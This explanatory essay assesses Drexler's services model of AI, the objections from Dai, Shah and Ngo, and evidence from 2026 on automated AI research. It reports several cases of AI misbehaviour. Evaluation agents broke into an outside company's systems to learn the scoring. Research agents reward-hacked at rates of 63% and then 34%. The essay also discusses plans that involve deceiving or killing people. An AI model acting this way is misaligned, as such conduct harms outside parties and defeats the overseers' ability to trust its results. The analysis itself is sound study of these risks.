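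Drexler writes that AGI, unlike comprehensive services, requires conceptual breakthroughs. Dai found little support for this. Drexler argues at length that an agent is no simpler than a collection of services, which might show that agents won't come first, but Dai wanted a reason to think they would come much later. Dai also thought that the chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared would give many people enough motive to build one. Shah guessed that Drexler would deny there was any such chance, because an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that in that case Drexler wouldn't need a special plan for defending against agents.

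Shah tried to defend the delay with an example. One service spends an hour making a plan for a long-term task, and another carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and together they can do almost anything, but Shah claimed the combination wouldn't have convergent instrumental goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. A one-hour limit on planning doesn't prevent the plan from involving deceiving people who might interfere, or even killing everyone.

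Shah conceded that he had "said the wrong thing" and that the dangerous goals could appear in the plan, even if the service that wrote it had no lasting goals. He still thought this was easier to deal with, because people can read a plan and reject it. But someone in a hurry could skip this review and have the planner write directly for the machine that carries out the plan. Shah eventually agreed that this was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough that everyone should accept them.

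Shah's own argument for a delay was that the methods of the time trained systems to do well over a limited period, and nobody clearly knew how to train one to plan over the very long term. Dai answered that nobody knew how to build many of the other services either, so there was no particular reason to expect long-term planning to come last. Dai also worried that harmful services could come first, because a narrow problem-solver might be enough to create a dangerous technology, while judging whether that technology is safe to release seems to require broad reasoning.

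Dai's objection weakens Drexler's hopes for safety more than his account of the intelligence explosion. In Dai's scenario, the services still come first, and people use them to build the agent. But if the agent follows within a week, there is no time to build the defenses. A longer gap would help only if governments cooperated. When asked how likely the world was to get both powerful services and enough coordination to control new agents, Shah said maybe 5%, but called the number completely made up.

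### Coming first and staying ahead

The critics accepted part of Drexler's forecast. Shah expected services to arrive before agents. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and he agreed that automating research would speed up AI progress. The critics mainly disputed whether services would ever become comprehensive, and whether they would stay ahead once agents arrived.

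Ngo thought Drexler might be right that AI services would spread through every industry but wrong that they could do fundamental research. For example, AI could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as lawyers do. Work on agents would continue at the same time, and agents would eventually overtake the services. Shah thought this was a good model, though not clearly better than Drexler's.

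The intelligence explosion can begin without a general agent, even if agents win in the end, if services can automate the last human parts of AI research before agents overtake services. But if those parts need the kind of broad, flexible understanding that Ngo used to write his critique, services would speed up research only until it reached those parts, and a general agent might have to do the rest.

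## How AI research has been automated so far: services, agents and speed

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the research at some of the companies that build them. Drexler was largely right that people would automate this work a piece at a time, without first building an agent that rewrites itself. He didn't expect a single general model to do so many of the pieces.

### One model in many roles

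Drexler revisited his report in 2023, when large language models such as GPT-4 could write code, translate, summarize documents and answer medical questions. He thought his abstract model still fit reality quite well, but admitted that the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but one general technology provided many of them, and developers adapted it to particular jobs with extra training or written instructions.

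In 2019 Drexler had claimed that an agent would be no simpler than a collection of services. Language models later showed that one training process can give one system a very broad range of abilities without anyone designing the parts. Drexler conceded that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)", and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought. He still saw little value in them, because developers can give a general model a narrow job.

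Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued the same year that Drexler's model needed an update more than a replacement. It left out foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett thought the omission forgivable, since the idea of adapting language models in this way had become popular only months before the report came out.

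One reader objected that even this gave Drexler too much credit. Drexler had described a modular world, in which people combine AI services much as they combine software products, but by 2023 there were three big laboratories with three big models. Millions of copies of GPT-4 were running, but they all had the same training, so in the reader's view they hardly counted as millions of AIs. The reader also said Drexler shouldn't get credit for predicting that AI would help human researchers, because everyone in the debate agreed that it was doing so. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, which didn't coordinate with its copies or pursue long-term goals. He added that people still divide up the work of human assistants who are good at many things.

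Barnett seems right about how people were using the models, and the reader seems right about what was inside the services. The similarity between the services matters mostly for safety, because Drexler relies on rival systems to catch each other's errors. This works less well if the rivals are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

In later essays, Drexler treats the general model as one component among many. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of automatic differentiation. Researchers once worked out by hand the formulas needed to train each family of networks, which was slow and error-prone. Once software did this, far more people could take up deep learning. Drexler argues that removing one such bottleneck brings a small gain, and that removing all of them would bring a revolution. He still doesn't think any single tool has to be general, but he grants that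 language models now provide a more integrated kind of generality, because they can interpret a request, use other tools and evaluate the results.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler treats recent developments as confirmation of his view. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that so-called agentic workflows organize work around tasks without giving the AI goals of its own. He makes a similar point in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay on his site *AI Prospects*, "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role."

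It's hard to see what would count against this reading. If a general model that directs other systems is just one more service, almost anything short of a single self-rewriting program fits the theory. Ngo had already complained that the word "service" could be applied this broadly. Even a sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, lists two relevant questions on which Drexler says little: when people would want agents despite having plenty of powerful non-agent systems, and what to make of models so large that only a few companies can compete.

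### A service that helped to train itself

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is probably the closest match to what Drexler described. It improves computer programs in a loop:

1. A person supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores any version of it.
2. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring program tests each new version, and the system builds on the best ones.

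AlphaEvolve used this loop to find a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve also made a kernel (a piece of low-level code) used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Drexler's point about single bottlenecks applies here too, because these figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that.

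Gemini therefore helped to train later versions of Gemini, but no model rewrote itself. AlphaEvolve produced ordinary code, which engineers could read, test and reject. This is recursive technology improvement, with a clearly limited task. But a general language model proposes the changes, whereas the controller in the 2017 architecture search could only pick from a short list. Shah had expected structured collections to contain larger and more capable single systems over time, and AlphaEvolve fits his forecast and Drexler's equally well.

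A more recent experiment came closer to the older idea of a machine that improves itself. According to the newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), the company Weco AI had one agent rewrite another agent that does research. The research agent went through seven versions in eight days without supervision, and the result beat two years of tuning by hand. The newsletter calls this recursive self-improvement, although the first agent was rewriting a different system, not itself. Someone could presumably put an improved research agent in charge of the next round. The distinction between improving itself and improving another system would then depend mainly on whether anyone tested the new version before using it.

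### Whether the systems stay on task

Drexler argued that optimizing a system for a limited task makes it more focused. His 2023 reassessment repeated the claim on the conditions that the task has limits and that the system's objective penalizes both resource use and effects outside the task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. This account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and investigated the incident.

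This is evidence against the simple version of Drexler's claim. An evaluation is a bounded job, but pressure to do well on it didn't keep the agents within its bounds. If METR is right about the motive, that pressure may even have led them to go outside, because knowing how a test is scored helps in getting a high score. Drexler's conditions make the claim harder to refute, since a large enough penalty for touching outside systems might have stopped the agents. But developers would have had to foresee the problem and detect violations reliably, which is much of what makes safety difficult.

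The incident is weaker evidence that capable systems will pursue long-term goals of their own, because an agent can cheat on a test without having any goal that extends past the test. These agents also ran on general models, which can do far more than any one evaluation requires, while in 2019 Drexler mostly had narrower systems in mind. By 2023 he found the shift to general models "far from reassuring", because a language model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent.

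The Weco AI experiment suggests that the choice of score makes a large difference. The outer agent judged the research agent by a hidden measure that the research agent couldn't game. Reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) fell from 63% to 34%. So optimization improved focus, as Drexler would expect, though 34% is still far too high for a service people are supposed to rely on.

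### Who does the work and how fast it goes

The companies disagree about how much automation has sped up their research, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated its model Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised.

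By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

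Both companies could be right, because Anthropic was estimating who led the work, while Google DeepMind was looking at how quickly its models improved. A laboratory can hand over a quarter of its work to AI and gain little speed if the remaining work or a shortage of computing power limits its progress. Counts of work can also be misleading because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easier. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster tasks went and how much more valuable the results were.

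Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, soon gave a different account. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which Drexler would call recursive technology improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own, which the company says it doesn't have yet. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of newer models than the October report covered, but without a number it's hard to tell how much his account conflicts with the report.

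An outside estimate exists only for Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and reviewing internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

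METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed, that would mean AI made it about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, automating 26% of the work would make it only 1.35 times as fast, even if the automated part took no time. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's 26% doesn't measure time saved. But if METR's guess is roughly right, the comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from AI helping with work that people lead.

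The guess is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The company's public statements had been a little more modest. In August it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in a private version of the same report it said the true figure was plausibly higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Earlier, in May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research, and found that the small sample and coarse questions made it nearly useless for that purpose.

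Other causes could explain faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But these models first appeared in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes them. They can't easily explain a further doubling after October 2025, although improvements in how developers train them might.

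Ngo doubted that services could do fundamental research, and METR's findings don't settle whether he was right. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon. A doubling of speed with people still doing the hardest parts is what Drexler's model predicts for partial automation, but his critics would also expect it before services reached their limits.

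### Algorithms and computing power

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks AI progress in recent years has come mainly from better algorithms. If it had come mainly from buying more chips, automated researchers could do little to speed it up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. METR was likewise confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic.

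This supports Drexler's argument, since designing algorithms is work that AI can take over. But researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms work, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory with a thousand automated researchers and too few chips would produce ideas faster than it could test them.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan objected that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures for several OpenAI models:

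| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text and still scored below both o1 and o3. Practice on tasks evidently made a large difference, which raises the question of where automated researchers would find enough tasks to practice on.

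### Reed's argument about practice

Tom Reed thinks that they mostly wouldn't find them inside a laboratory. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that fully automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed's argument runs roughly as follows:

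- AI systems become good at what they get to practice, so skill at AI research won't automatically bring skill at everything else.
- For most jobs, companies have descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work.
- Learning more efficiently doesn't help when there is no relevant data to learn from.
- Simulations can't fill the gap, partly because automated researchers can't judge success at a job they don't yet understand, and partly because some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until someone tries to sell them something.

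Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which takes time. An isolated laboratory might produce systems that keep improving on its tests but do worse than expected elsewhere. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. If scores can overstate quality this much in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, they could overstate it more in management or diplomacy.

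The evidence from 2026 is compatible with this but does little to confirm it. AlphaEvolve works where a program can score the results. METR found its doubling on well-specified tasks and was unsure how far it carried over to the wider world. But well-specified tasks are also the easiest to measure, so faster progress elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

Reed's argument is weakest on systems that could learn a new job as they go. He doubts that a laboratory could develop a good general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But a laboratory could keep some families of problems in programming, mathematics and games out of training, then check whether a method learns them quickly from scratch. Humans learned to fly aircraft and trade bonds even though their brains didn't evolve for either task. If such a method carried over to ordinary jobs, AI would still need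 real-world practice, but perhaps only days of it, rather than the long and costly effort Reed expects. Laboratories also already sell their models to customers and can learn from some of that use.

Drexler's model is compatible with much of the objection, because he always expected new services to need correction once people used them outside the laboratory. An intelligence explosion in AI research could therefore happen even if Reed is right, but the services would take longer to become comprehensive. The delay would be longest for jobs like negotiating a peace treaty, where there are few chances to practice and each failure does serious harm.
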